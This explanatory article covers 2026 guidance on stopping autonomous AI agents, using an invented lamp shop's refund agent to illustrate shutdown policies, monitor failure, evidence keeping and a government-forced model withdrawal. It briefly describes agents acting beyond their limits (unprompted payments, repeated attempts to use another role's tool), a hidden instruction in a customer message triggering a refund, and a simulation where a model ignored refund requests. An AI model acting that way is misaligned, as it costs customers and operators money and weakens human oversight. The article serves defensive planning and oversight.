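The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026, mainly for organisations that let agents work with significant autonomy. Formal guidance will replace it. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes the agency's advice that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug". The NCSC doesn't appear to set a time limit for stopping an agent, so a shop has to choose its own.

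The NCSC also recommends naming the people responsible for each agent and starting new agents during office hours, when more staff are watching. It warns that an agent on a long task may lose important instructions when the software compresses its earlier conversation. A refund agent could lose its $200 limit this way after a few hours' work. Operators can repeat critical instructions, but the NCSC says they shouldn't rely on instructions alone. A hard cap in the gate still applies if the agent loses the instruction.

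### The October practices

On 16 October 2026 NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency published ten practices for incidents in "super intelligence training and evaluation". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, so it also covers the AI a lamp shop might use.

The practices use the new term "control incident" for cases where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine the operator's limits or human oversight. According to the National Law Review, one of the agencies' examples is executing unauthorised financial transactions. The agencies count an action as instructed even if the instruction came from an attacker.

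In the invented shop, a payments agent that paid a supplier on its own initiative would probably have caused a control incident. A refund agent that paid $180 because of a hidden instruction in a customer's message would not have, although the shop would lose the money either way. If an agent tried five times, unprompted, to use another role's tool and the gate blocked each call, that might count as a near miss. The agencies use that term for an event that presented a foreseeable risk of an incident. The definition of a control incident may help with reports and insurance forms, but it is a poor trigger for a kill switch, because staff often can't tell whether an attacker was involved until they have stopped the agent and read its logs.

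The practices are more useful on shutdown. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should have shutdown policies for unintended activity, for failed controls, and for monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering. A shop could easily overlook a failed monitor, because a broken refund counter shows the same zero as a quiet hour. At the invented shop's usual rate of 12 refunds an hour, the Poisson model puts the chance of an hour with no refunds at about 6 in a million. To detect a failure in less than an hour, the shop can have the counter send a signal every minute, even when there are no refunds, and stop the refund role if several signals in a row fail to arrive.

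When an incident happens, the agencies recommend automatically shutting down the affected agent's run, pausing similar agents and revoking the credentials it used. They also recommend keeping records of both refused and completed tool calls. People should verify the key facts, and a model from a different family should cross-check them. Before a restart, operators should confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work, and that the improved controls would have caught the incident. Senior leaders should also find the remaining risk acceptable.

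Keeping so much evidence can conflict with privacy rules. A refund agent's logs contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, and a shop that deletes such data after 30 days could destroy the records it needs to explain a fault from six weeks ago. The National Law Review advises settling this conflict before an incident.

The practices are voluntary and may also apply to businesses that use highly capable agents, although these businesses aren't the main audience. Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green predict in the National Law Review that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. A court might find that benchmark harder to apply to a small shop than to an AI developer.

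NIST plans to revise its general advice on computer incidents, and MeriTalk reports that a possible second part would cover AI that malfunctions or does harm without any attack. That part would fit a runaway refund agent much better than the October practices do. NIST's report IR 8621 summarises a May workshop with over 400 participants and sets no requirements. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants warned that cutting off one computer may not contain an agent that can use several connected services. They also wanted more attention to credential revocation and to what suppliers must do after an incident.

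### Bills, executive orders and a model that disappeared

Members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. As of 4 October, when Perez finished the current version of his article, Congress had passed no law requiring anyone to be able to stop an AI system. A Senate bill that includes an emergency button has not become law either. Another Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, but it does not concern refunds.

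In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required a "full shutdown" capability. The bill was aimed at developers of very large models, not businesses that use them. California now also has an executive order on AI shutoffs, but a governor's order generally directs state agencies and doesn't by itself create duties for private businesses.

Britain is considering changing its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before the House of Lords, to improve the reporting of serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that the plans contain no new regulatory power, timetable or duty for AI developers. She added that any reporting duty might cover only operators of essential services, which would exclude the invented shop.

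A government order to a model supplier can stop a shop's agents if they run on that supplier's models. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez recounts that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 had been publicly available for three days and didn't return worldwide until 1 July.

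Suppose the invented shop had just moved its refund agent to Fable 5. It would have received about 6,840 refund requests in those 19 days, and staff would have needed 570 hours to handle them at five minutes per request. A shop can avoid most of that work by keeping a second model ready and testing the agent with it in advance.

### Does "The Law of Stop" hold up?

Perez argues that a kill switch is only the technical part of stopping a system, and that the law must also settle who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it and whose knowledge counts. Even a simple stop button can fail because nobody presses it. At a Massachusetts station in February 2026, people walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

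For his main evidence, Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where somebody could have stopped it, in cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring they mostly lacked the legal authority to intervene, while in cases involving physical harm or AI agents they mostly lacked the technical means.

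The 80% figure probably overstates how often stops fail, because a company that stops a faulty agent after two minutes rarely makes the news. But the distinction between authority and means is useful. A shop already has the authority to turn off its own refund agent, so its problem is mainly technical. Authority becomes a problem when the shop needs someone else to act, such as a bank that must block a key or a model supplier that controls access. The shop can settle much of this authority in contracts, without waiting for a new law.

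Perez also found that no instrument he examined fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to restart. Twelve days after he finished, the October practices addressed all three. This weakens his criticism of official guidance but not his criticism of binding law, because the practices are voluntary.

He proposes a legal duty to keep the means of stopping an AI agent at every point where someone could halt it. He would also give public authorities emergency power over the infrastructure that AI runs on, and access to the evidence they would need to use that power. The duty would add little for an agent that refunds too much, because the shop loses its own money and already has a strong reason to build a switch. The case for a law is stronger when the agent's mistakes cost other people money. An agent that ignores refund requests, as Claude Opus 5 did in a simulation,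 or that charges customers $90 for a $60 lamp, makes money for its owner, who may have little reason to stop it unless the law requires it.
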